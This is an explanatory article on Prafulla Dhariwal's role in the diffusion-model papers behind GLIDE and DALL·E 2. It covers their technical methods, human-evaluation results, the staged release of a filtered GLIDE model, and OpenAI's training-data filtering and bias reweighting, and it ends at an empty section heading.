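# Prafulla Dhariwal's role in GLIDE and DALL·E 2 and their staged release

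## What did Dhariwal contribute to GLIDE and DALL·E 2?

Prafulla Dhariwal is a researcher at OpenAI who shares first-author credit on two papers about generating pictures from written descriptions. The first, from December 2021, introduced GLIDE, which turns a caption into a 256-by-256-pixel image and can repaint an erased part of an existing picture to fit a new caption. The second, from April 2022, describes the design behind DALL·E 2, which makes 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images and can produce variations on a picture or blend two pictures. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) dates the modern age of photorealistic image generation from DALL·E 2's release.

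Both systems use diffusion models, a kind of image generator that Dhariwal and a colleague, Alex Nichol, had improved in two papers earlier in 2021. Those two papers are the clearest record of Dhariwal's contribution, because the GLIDE and DALL·E 2 papers have more authors and do not list what each one did.

### Diffusion models and CLIP

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To train one, researchers take a real image $x_0$, pick a step number $t$, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

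$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so the image is slightly grainy at early steps and close to pure static at late steps. A neural network estimates the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise that was added.

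To generate an image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, moves to a slightly cleaner image, and repeats until a picture remains. Each noising step has to be small so that a bell curve is a good description of the possible cleaner images one step back, and the model needs only a centre and a width for that curve. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the approach in 2015, and Dhariwal and Nichol built on the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel presented in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

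CLIP, the other ingredient, scores how well a caption fits an image and does not generate anything itself. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns the caption into a vector. Training raises the dot product of the two vectors when the image and caption belong together and lowers it when they do not, so the dot product can then be used as the score for any image and caption. Dhariwal is not one of CLIP's twelve authors, nor one of the first DALL·E's eight. The first DALL·E appeared in early 2021 and generated images as a sequence of discrete codes, without diffusion.

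### The two papers of 2021

In early 2021, diffusion models made good images but were slow. A model trained with 4,000 diffusion steps took several minutes to make one image on a modern graphics processor. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) reduced that to seconds, partly by accident, in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*.

Their starting point was the width of the bell curve at each backward step. Ho and colleagues had fixed it in advance, and had found, oddly, that the largest and the smallest reasonable values gave equally good images. Nichol and Dhariwal showed that the two values nearly coincide except at the very end of the cleaning, where the changes are too fine to see. Those last steps matter a great deal, however, for likelihood, a statistical measure of how well a model fits real data. So they had the network output a number $v$ that sets the width between the two extremes,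 $\beta_t$ and $\tilde\beta_t$:

$$\Sigma = \exp\big(v\log\beta_t + (1-v)\log\tilde\beta_t\big)$$

Likelihood improved, as they had intended. What surprised them was that a model with learned widths could also skip most of its steps. A hundred were enough for nearly the best quality it could reach, and fifty still gave good samples, while models with fixed widths got much worse when cut short. (Below fifty steps a rival method called DDIM did better, and Dhariwal and Nichol later used it in that range themselves.)

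The same paper compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were then the leading image generators and make a picture in a single pass. Image generators are usually judged by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones in the feature space of an image-recognition network. A lower score is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the larger diffusion model scored 2.92 at 64 by 64 pixels, against 4.06 for the GAN BigGAN-deep. At 256 by 256 pixels, the GAN was still well ahead, scoring 6.95 against the diffusion model's 12.26.

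Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) closed that gap a few months later in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They guessed that the gap existed because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and because GANs, unlike diffusion models, could give up variety in exchange for quality.

The first guess led Dhariwal and Nichol to a better network. They took the usual design, which shrinks an image through a stack of layers and then enlarges it again, and changed it piece by piece, training each version on ImageNet. They improved it by using attention (the mechanism that relates distant parts of an image to one another) at three scales instead of one, running four attention units side by side instead of one, and adopting BigGAN's blocks for shrinking and enlarging. Together the three changes lowered the FID from 15.33 to about 12.2 at the same point in training. A deeper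 network also helped, but they didn't use one because it took longer to train than a wider network of the same quality. They called the result ADM, for "ablated diffusion model". According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), it became the default network for later work.

The second guess led to classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol trained an image classifier on noisy pictures, so that at any stage of the cleaning it could estimate the probability that a half-finished image belonged to a class $y$, a corgi for instance. The gradient of the logarithm of that probability gives the direction in which the pixels must change for the image to score higher as a corgi. At every step the sampler shifts the centre of the bell curve, $\mu$, that way:

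$$\hat\mu = \mu + \gamma\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the gradient scale, and most of the practical gain came from increasing it. In first trials, on a model trained without class labels, a scale of 1 produced images that the classifier assigned about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class to a person. With a larger scale, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked like the intended class. Multiplying the gradient by $\gamma$ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power $\gamma$, which exaggerates differences. If the classifier gives one image twice the probability of another, a scale of 10 increases that ratio from 2 to 1,024.

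Guidance makes the generated images less varied. The figures below are for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, with an ADM that did receive class labels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
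| ADM, gradient scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| ADM, gradient scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

With moderate classifier guidance, the diffusion model beat BigGAN-deep on FID and had nearly twice its recall. Dhariwal and Nichol also reported that BigGAN-deep still offered a better trade-off between precision and recall above a certain level of precision, that diffusion models were still slower than GANs, and that their guidance method required labelled images.

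They credited the basic idea, steering a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients, to Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and to a 2020 paper by Yang Song and colleagues. They added to it by amplifying the gradients, measuring the resulting trade-off between variety and quality, and making the method work on a large and varied set of images. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who soon devised a competing method, acknowledged the importance of this step in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They wrote that nobody had known how to make this trade-off in a diffusion model before, and that obvious tricks such as adding less noise during sampling had failed.

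### What GLIDE and DALL·E 2 took over

Classifier guidance, the best-known idea in Dhariwal's 2021 work, uses a classifier to steer denoising towards a class. Near the end of the GAN paper, Dhariwal and Nichol suggested that a version of CLIP trained on noisy images should be able to steer it towards a caption in the same way. Seven months later, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) tried this in *GLIDE*. It worked, but less well than Ho and Salimans's classifier-free guidance, which needs no second network, and they chose that for GLIDE instead.

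GLIDE kept more of the less famous parts of Dhariwal and Nichol's earlier work. Its networks use the learned widths from the first 2021 paper. Its main network is the ADM they had built for 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures, widened to about 2.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), with a further 1.2 billion in a new component that reads the caption. The network takes in a summary of the text instead of a class label. A second network, which enlarges the result to 256 by 256 pixels, also follows their ImageNet design, with more width and with text added.

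DALL·E 2 builds indirectly on much of this work. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) divides image generation into two steps. One model predicts a CLIP image vector from the caption, and another, the decoder, turns that vector into a picture. The decoder is a modified GLIDE, and the two networks that enlarge its output, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side, are ADMs. The tools for altering an existing picture depend on a procedure from an appendix to the GAN paper, which recovers the noise from which the decoder can rebuild that picture. The new element was the step from caption to CLIP vector, and the 2021 papers don't indicate who thought of it.

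### How the papers divide the credit

GLIDE has eight authors. Nichol, Dhariwal and Aditya Ramesh come first, and a note marks them as equal contributors and gives their addresses for correspondence. Pranav Shyam, Pamela Mishkin, Bob McGrew, Ilya Sutskever and Mark Chen follow. The DALL·E 2 paper has five authors, in the order Ramesh, Dhariwal, Nichol, Casey Chu and Chen, and marks the first four as equal contributors. Neither paper states who did which part.

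The two 2021 papers also carry an equal-contribution mark, with Nichol listed first on one and Dhariwal first on the other. Everything credited to Dhariwal above is therefore equally Nichol's, and no published source separates their contributions. Dhariwal and Nichol had already published on diffusion, and Ramesh had co-written the CLIP and first DALL·E papers, so they may have divided the work on the later papers along those lines. This is only a guess from author lists, and people on small teams often work outside their old specialities.

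### Research and release policy

One group of people wrote the papers, and a largely different group decided who could use the systems. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page credits staff by role. It lists only the paper's five authors under "Research Advancements", and nineteen other people under communications, policy, legal, operations, safety and security.

Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry wrote the main safety document, a system card titled "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". All but Sastry are in that policy group, and he is in the page's acknowledgements. Ramesh and colleagues discuss the risks only briefly and refer readers to the card for an analysis of the risks of the DALL·E 2 preview. Others also spoke for the company as access widened. Joanne Jang, from the engineering and product group, signed OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022),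 and Ahmad, a policy researcher, answered questions about the system's risks in KQED's radio interview *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*.

The two groups overlapped somewhat. Mishkin, first author of the system card, is also an author of GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues thank six people for discussing their models' "societal implications", and four of the six appear a few months later in DALL·E 2's policy credits. Researchers also did safety work. OpenAI's post on pre-training mitigations (2022) explains how the company filtered DALL·E 2's training images, but its body text names no one at OpenAI as responsible. Both *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) cite the post as Nichol's alone. Colleagues may have helped him, but the citations give no reason to credit the filtering to Dhariwal in particular.

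Dhariwal and seven co-authors did sign one text about release, the safety section of the GLIDE paper. It warns of disinformation and deepfakes and gives reasons for publishing only a smaller model trained on filtered images. Dhariwal was willing to endorse that position in print, but the section doesn't show whether Dhariwal worked on these questions or argued for the same position inside OpenAI.

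No known post or interview has Dhariwal personally discussing the risks of generated images or the staged release. Dhariwal's undated personal site has a short biography and a long list of publications, with nothing on either subject. It describes Dhariwal as a research scientist at OpenAI working on generative models and unsupervised learning. The publications include the paper on DALL·E 3, the next system in the series, where Dhariwal is twelfth of fifteen authors.

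## How do the two systems turn text into images, and what did the tests show?

GLIDE and DALL·E 2 both take the caption as an input while they remove noise from an image, but in GLIDE's tests, using the caption this way alone gave mediocre pictures. Much of the quality comes from classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the caption's effect at every step.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans devised the method and described it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the caption and once with a blank in its place. The sampler then combines the two estimates:

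$$\text{guided} = \text{uncaptioned} + s\times(\text{captioned} - \text{uncaptioned})$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one pixel the network estimates 0.2 without the caption and 0.5 with it. If $s = 1$, the result is 0.5, the same as with no guidance. If $s = 3$, the result is $0.2 + 3\times(0.5-0.2) = 1.1$, so the caption shifts the estimate three times as far as it does when $s = 1$.

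The formula does the job of a classifier without containing one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a caption $c$ belongs to a noisy image $x_t$ satisfies

$$\log p(c\mid x_t) = \log p(x_t\mid c) - \log p(x_t) + \text{constant}$$

A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to the gradient of the image's log-probability. Subtracting the uncaptioned estimate from the captioned one therefore gives the direction in which the caption becomes more probable. This holds exactly only if both estimates are perfect. Ho and Salimans pointed out that with real networks the difference need not be the gradient of any classifier, and they had to test whether the method worked. The method slows generation because the network runs twice at every step.

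The network also has to learn to work without a caption. Nichol, Dhariwal and their co-authors first trained GLIDE with captions throughout, then fine-tuned it with 20% of the captions blanked. Ho and Salimans's tests on ImageNet suggest that 20% is a sensible share, since blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well and blanking half worked worse.

### GLIDE's networks and inpainting

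GLIDE makes a small image and then enlarges it. The base network, with 3.5 billion parameters, produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels. It includes a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, which turns the caption into a series of vectors. The last vector summarizes the caption in place of a class label, and the attention layers use the whole series, so each region of the image can draw on individual words. A second diffusion model, with 1.5 billion parameters, uses the small image and the caption to produce a version of 256 by 256 pixels.

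Nichol and colleagues trained these networks on the first DALL·E's dataset of about 250 million captioned images, with roughly the same amount of computing. Generating one image took 15 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

They also trained GLIDE for inpainting, which means repainting an erased part of a picture. A diffusion model can do this without special training if the program pastes a noisy copy of the known part back in after every step. But the network then receives only a noisy version of the surroundings, which sometimes left flaws along the edges in early experiments. So they fine-tuned GLIDE on images with random regions erased and gave the network four extra input channels, three for the colours of the surviving part and one to mark the hole.

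The filled region could match the surrounding light, shadows and even painting style. In one demonstration, the researchers generated a cozy living room, then added a painting of a corgi, a coffee table and a vase of flowers, erasing a region and writing a caption for each. The fine-tuned model sometimes ignored the caption and filled the region with whatever suited the surroundings.

### Why classifier-free guidance beat CLIP guidance

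Nichol and colleagues compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which adapts the classifier guidance of Dhariwal and Nichol's GAN paper. CLIP takes over the classifier's role, and the sampler shifts each step towards a higher match between the image vector $f(x_t)$ and the caption vector $g(c)$:

$$\hat\mu = \mu + \gamma\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance, as it did for classifier guidance. Ordinary CLIP was trained only on clean images, so they trained a version on noisy images to use for guidance.

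Automatic measures gave conflicting results. Classifier-free guidance gave a better trade-off between precision and recall, but CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, much more. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images with features that raise the CLIP score without improving the match as a person would see it. Separate CLIP models guided and scored the images, so any such features would have had to raise the scores of both. That is plausible because the two models had the same training objective and much of the same data.

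To settle the matter they asked people. Evaluators saw two images at a time and chose the more photorealistic one, or the one that better matched a caption. A tie counted as half a win for each side. There were 1,000 comparisons for each question, with captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. Nichol and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

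$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

For photorealism, classifier-free guidance scored 82.7 and CLIP guidance scored −73.2, which implies that people would prefer the classifier-free image about 71% of the time. For caption match, the scores were 110.9 and 29.3, which implies that they would prefer it about 62% of the time.

Images made without guidance scored −88.6 for photorealism and −106.2 for caption match. CLIP guidance therefore improved caption match, by the equivalent of about a 69% win rate over no guidance, but barely improved realism. The human test confirms that the CLIP score overrated the method, though it doesn't establish that adversarial features were the reason. Ho and Salimans had a similar worry about classifier guidance, which they compared to an attack on an image classifier. They wondered whether it did well on FID and similar measures partly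 because those measures also depend on classifiers.

### Guidance, model size and the comparison with DALL·E

Nichol and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE on the full dataset to see whether the large model had been worth training. The Elo scores here come from a separate test, so they can't be compared with the ones above.

| Model | Guidance scale | Photorealism | Caption match |
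|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 1 (none) | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million parameters | 4 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 1 (none) | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 3 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Adding guidance to the small model raised photorealism by 160 points, while making the model more than ten times larger without guidance raised it by 108. For caption match, the gains were 207 and 109 points. Guidance roughly doubles the computation needed to generate an image, a much smaller increase than using a network ten times larger. The two improvements also add up, and the large model with guidance was clearly the best of the four.

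GLIDE beat the first DALL·E in 87% of comparisons for photorealism and 69% for caption match. In this test, DALL·E generated many images for each caption and CLIP selected the best match, while GLIDE's images were not filtered. Without CLIP's selection, and with DALL·E's other settings unchanged, GLIDE won 84% of comparisons for photorealism and 80% for caption match. The selection therefore helped DALL·E match captions but had no clear effect on its realism, much the same result as CLIP guidance had produced for GLIDE.

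DALL·E's images were also blurry, because it builds them from a limited set of codes. When Nichol and colleagues encoded GLIDE's images the same way, GLIDE's win rates fell to 66% and 61%. So sharpness accounts for a good part of the 87%, but GLIDE still won more often, with less than a third of DALL·E's 12 billion parameters.

GLIDE's FID was 12.24. To calculate this score, researchers summarise the features of the real and of the generated images by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together, and measure the distance between the two summaries:

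$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images. The score gets worse if the generated images look wrong on average or vary less than real ones.

GLIDE's FID score comes from 30,000 images generated from MS-COCO captions. DALL·E scored about 28 on the same test. Neither system had trained on MS-COCO, and the best system that had, a GAN called LAFITE, scored 8.12. GLIDE's best FID came at a guidance scale of 1.5, but people preferred its images at a scale of 3. The difference makes sense because someone comparing two pictures can't tell that a model keeps making similar ones.

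### How unCLIP works

Ramesh and colleagues call DALL·E 2's two-step design unCLIP, because it generates images by running CLIP's image network in reverse. For an image $x$ with caption $y$ and CLIP image vector $z$, they write the probability of the image as

$$P(x\mid y) = P(x\mid z, y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

The prior, the model for $P(z\mid y)$, takes the caption and CLIP's vector for the caption and generates an image vector that could go with them. Many vectors are possible, since a caption leaves most of a picture open. Ramesh and colleagues built two versions. The autoregressive version predicted the vector piece by piece, each from the ones before. The diffusion version removes noise from a vector instead of an image. It generates two candidate vectors and keeps the one closer to the caption's. The diffusion version did better in their comparisons and needed less computing to train.

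The decoder, the model for $P(x\mid z,y)$, is GLIDE's base network with the image vector as an extra input. The two upsamplers that enlarge its picture don't use the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that the caption made no difference.

| Part | Parameters | Produces | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion prior | 1 billion | CLIP image vector | 64 |
| Decoder | 3.5 billion | 64 × 64 image | 250 |
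| First upsampler | 700 million | 256 × 256 image | 27 |
| Second upsampler | 300 million | 1,024 × 1,024 image | 15 |

*An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger, 2024) describes DALL·E 2 as a 3.5-billion-parameter model, surprisingly smaller than the first DALL·E. That figure covers only the decoder. Not counting CLIP, DALL·E 2's four parts have about 5.5 billion parameters in total, which is still less than half of the first DALL·E's 12 billion.

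CLIP already turns captions into vectors of the same kind, so Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the prior was necessary. When they gave the caption's own vector to a decoder trained on image vectors, the images were reasonable, but FID was 16.55, against 7.99 with a prior. A decoder trained on caption vectors from the start came much closer, at 9.16. The prior helped modestly compared with this second decoder, and people preferred the version with a prior 57% of the time for photorealism and 53% for caption match, with a margin of error of about three points.

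Another advantage of working from image vectors is that the vector can come from an existing picture. To make variations, the program keeps the picture's vector and runs the decoder with new randomness. To blend two pictures, it uses vectors that lie between theirs. To edit a photograph with words, it moves the photograph's vector in the direction given by the difference between two caption vectors. For example, the difference between the captions for a landscape in winter and a landscape in fall can be used to change the season.

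### How unCLIP compared with GLIDE

Ramesh and colleagues used the same kind of human test to compare unCLIP with GLIDE, and added a diversity test in which people compared two grids of sixteen images made from a single caption. With the diffusion prior, unCLIP won 48.9% of the comparisons for photorealism, 45.3% for caption match and 70.5% for diversity, again with a margin of error of about three points. The two systems were therefore about equally realistic, GLIDE followed captions slightly better, and unCLIP's images were much more varied.

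GLIDE's images are more varied with less guidance, so the result might have depended on the guidance setting. Ramesh and colleagues therefore tested GLIDE at several guidance scales. At a scale of 2, it was very close to unCLIP in realism and caption match, but its images were still less varied.

Guidance affects the two systems differently because they fix the content of an image at different stages. In GLIDE, guidance acts on everything at once, so the images converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes as the scale rises. In unCLIP, the prior fixes most of these in the image vector before the decoder starts. Guidance on the decoder then improves the light and shadows, for example in a picture of red roses in a green vase, without making the compositions of different pictures more alike.

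On MS-COCO, unCLIP had an FID of 10.39 against GLIDE's 12.24 (lower is better), then the best result for any system not trained on that collection. FID penalises a lack of variety, so it favours unCLIP's main strength. The lower score doesn't mean that individual pictures looked better, and the human test suggests that they didn't.

### Mixed-up colours and garbled text

CLIP's image vectors can hold information about an object even when CLIP misidentifies it. If someone puts a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP can assign a probability of nearly 100% to the picture showing an iPod. Yet when Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder the vector of such a picture, it produced apples and never an iPod.

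The vectors poorly record which property belongs to which object. Asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, unCLIP mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues traced the problem to the CLIP vector, because colours and sizes also changed places when they encoded existing pictures and decoded them again without using the prior. They had kept GLIDE's direct caption input in the decoder partly to prevent such errors, but it helped little. The problem probably comes from CLIP's training, in which the model had to pick the right caption out of a batch of unrelated ones. Detecting cubes, red and blue is usually enough to do that, regardless of how they are arranged.

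The system also wrote garbled text on signs. The vector may not store spelling precisely, and the caption reaches the network in chunks of several letters, which hide how a word is spelled. Busy scenes such as Times Square lacked fine detail, probably because the decoder composes the whole picture at 64 by 64 pixels and the upsamplers can only refine that image.

All these scores are for the research models. The public used a production version of DALL·E 2, which was similar in size but had a modified architecture and was trained for longer on a larger dataset that OpenAI had filtered for safety and aesthetic quality. It was also changed to allow inpainting and to prevent unwanted memorisation of training images. Ramesh and colleagues did not publish separate scores for this version, so the human tests are only an approximate guide to what users got.

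The scores are also out of date. In March 2025, the image generator built into GPT-4o replaced DALL·E in ChatGPT, and OpenAI (2025) describes it as autoregressive, not a diffusion model. OpenAI declined to disclose the architecture of the next major version, Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) doesn't specify an architecture either.

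## What was removed from the training data, and what did the filtering do?

OpenAI did not release the GLIDE model that had done so well in the human tests. Nichol and colleagues explain that it lets unskilled users quickly make convincing edits to existing pictures, so releasing it without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images of people or events). They also thought users might unintentionally spread the biases of its training data.

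OpenAI published three smaller networks instead of the full GLIDE model, all trained on filtered images: the 300-million-parameter GLIDE (filtered), its upsampler, and a CLIP model trained on noised images for research on CLIP guidance. Anyone could download these networks and run them privately, so OpenAI could not block requests or withdraw access later. Apart from the model's small size, the training data filters were the only protection against misuse.

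### Filters for people, violence and hate symbols

Nichol and colleagues started with several hundred million images from the internet, mostly different from those used for CLIP and the first DALL·E. They removed pictures of people because many likely abuses involve people. To train a filter, they labelled several thousand random images by whether they contained a person or a humanlike object. They took three crops of each image, at the middle and the two ends of its longer side, ran them through CLIP and averaged the resulting vectors. They then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points, on these averages to separate images with people from the rest.

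They shifted the boundary until the classifier missed fewer than 1% of the images with people, which meant rejecting more harmless images. They then ran it on another 1,024 images, looked through the ones it had passed, and found no people. An earlier version had missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden, but those errors disappeared when they switched to a CLIP model that works at a finer resolution.

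A check of this size can't rule out that a small share of images with people got through. Even if all 1,024 images had passed the filter and none showed a person, the true share could still have been as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 300,000 images in a collection of 100 million.

For violence, Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to search the collection for words such as "weapon", and trained a similar classifier on a few hundred examples. They then used active learning, in which they labelled images the classifier was least certain about, retrained it, and repeated the process several times. The violence filter also missed nothing in a check of 1,024 images.

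The same kind of search turned up very few hate symbols, perhaps because the websites that supplied the images had already removed most of them. So the researchers used a search engine to collect pictures of two symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and trained a classifier on those. They expected the classifier to have a strong American and Western bias, and thought other hate symbols had probably stayed in the training data.

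### What the tests of GLIDE (filtered) found

Nichol and colleagues then red-teamed the model by trying to make it produce harmful images. None of their prompts produced a recognizable picture of a human. They also generated images for 30,000 captions from the training data, inspected those closest to the original pictures, and found no faithful copies.

The model still reproduced stereotypes about people after the filtering removed people from the training images. It produced more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and it tended to produce church-like buildings for "a religious place". Classifier-free guidance made the preference for churches stronger, probably because guidance reduces variety. If most of the religious places in the training data are churches, guidance will favour churches even more.

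GLIDE (filtered) could also still do inpainting. A user can supply a photograph of a person and have the model repaint what is around them, and no filter on the training data prevents that. Nichol and colleagues left the possible misuse of inpainting for further research.

When researchers paired the filtered GLIDE model with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered images, it regained some ability to produce facelike or hateful images. But the same CLIP model did about as well with an unrelated public image generator. The new CLIP model, trained on noisy images, gave no significant advantage over existing CLIP models for producing violent images or images of people.

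These results support only the claim that the release added little to what people could already do, not that the filtered model was harmless in itself. The comparison also depends on what was already public, and some of that came from OpenAI. The company had released CLIP, and another test with the same public program used the image generator from Dhariwal and Nichol's GAN paper.

The filtering also made the model less capable. Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE (filtered) with the 300-million-parameter model trained on their full dataset. Both could make realistic images, but the unfiltered model was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The filtered model was also worse at drawing a recycling symbol or an orange triangle, although no filter had targeted either. The researchers attributed this to its smaller dataset. Because the two datasets also came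 from largely different sources, the comparison can't show how much of the loss was due to the filters.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, cite GLIDE (filtered) as evidence that removing images of people from the training data is enough to stop a model from drawing people on request, though they note that such a model is far less general than any commercial or open one. They tested a narrower filter that removed only images of children, using a harmless stand-in for the abusive content. The filter gave limited protection when users could use the model only through a company's interface, and none when they had the weights and could train the model further. It also made some innocent related subjects, such as playgrounds, harder to generate.

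The second result applies directly to GLIDE (filtered), because OpenAI published its weights. In February 2022, about two months after the release, *LAIONIDE* (Mullis, 2022) offered a version of the model trained further on general web images.

### DALL·E 2's filters

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI instead left people in the training data and removed images of graphic violence and sexual content, according to its June 2022 post on pre-training mitigations. The method was similar to GLIDE's, but with a more thorough search for the classifier's mistakes. To find harmless images that the classifier wrongly rejected, people labelled images it had flagged. To find harmful images that it missed, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. The team then searched the whole collection for similar images and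 labelled those too.

The team preferred to remove too much data rather than too little, reasoning that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

The team trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, to see what the filters did. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and less violent images when asked for such content. OpenAI did not say how much less, but the filtered model almost never drew guns for the prompt "military protest", according to a caption from OpenAI's post quoted in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022).

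A controlled experiment gives a better idea of the size of such effects. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on sets of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe pictures. They generated 10,000 images with each resulting model, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones meant to elicit unsafe images. They then used an automatic classifier to judge the output.

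| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the original collection. Removing all of them lowered the success rate of adversarial prompts by about a fifth and made no measurable difference to ordinary prompts or to image quality. The share of unsafe training images affected sexual content and nudity most, and had no clear relation to hate or self-harm. OpenAI's decision to filter sexual images therefore looks sensible, and a filter for hateful images may achieve less.

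The model trained on no unsafe images still produced many. Some of these could have resulted from pictures the filter had missed, so Friedrich and colleagues also removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe. Across all 10,000 prompts, the unsafe share fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They suspect the model can assemble unsafe scenes from things it learned from harmless pictures. This may be why GLIDE's people filter came so much closer to achieving its own aim. A model trained on almost no pictures of people has little to assemble them from, whereas DALL·E 2 had learned to draw people and its training data lacked only certain kinds of pictures of them.

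### Fewer women, and how OpenAI corrected for it

In OpenAI's comparison, the filtered GLIDE model unexpectedly drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew more men than women. The team suspected that the filters had removed more pictures of women than of men, so they counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that pictures of women in the data may be sexualized more often, and that the classifiers may themselves be biased despite efforts to prevent it.

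The captions changed much less than the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. The filters may have had a larger effect on the kinds of pictures the model associates with executives, or guidance may have exaggerated a small difference, as it did with churches.

A 2022 Vox article in the AI Incident Database presents the problem as a trade-off, because OpenAI had filtered sexual content partly to avoid harm to women. OpenAI responded by keeping the filters and giving more weight in training to the kinds of images they had removed at higher rates. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Counting each dog image twice in training gives cats and dogs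 equal weight again.

Real images don't divide so neatly into groups, so the team trained a classifier to estimate whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, when both were equally likely. The weight of the image is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

In the example, dogs are one-half of the unfiltered data and one-third of the filtered data. The probability that a dog picture came from the unfiltered set is $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3}=0.6$, so its weight is $0.6/0.4=1.5$. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original balance.

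The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every picture that passes the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that could identify exactly which pictures the filter rejects would give all the others the same weight and correct nothing. The team therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad categories but not predict whether the filter would reject a particular picture.

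After more training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples of bias the team had found. The changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, one an increase and the other a decrease. It is not quite certain which word increased, because OpenAI reverses the order of the two words when reporting this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* gives the original figures in the right order, with 14% for "woman".

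Reweighting only undoes the bias that filtering adds. The unfiltered model already tended to show executives as men, and a perfect correction would restore that tendency. OpenAI dealt with the remaining bias separately in July 2022 by changing the system around the model, a change it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

### Removing duplicate images

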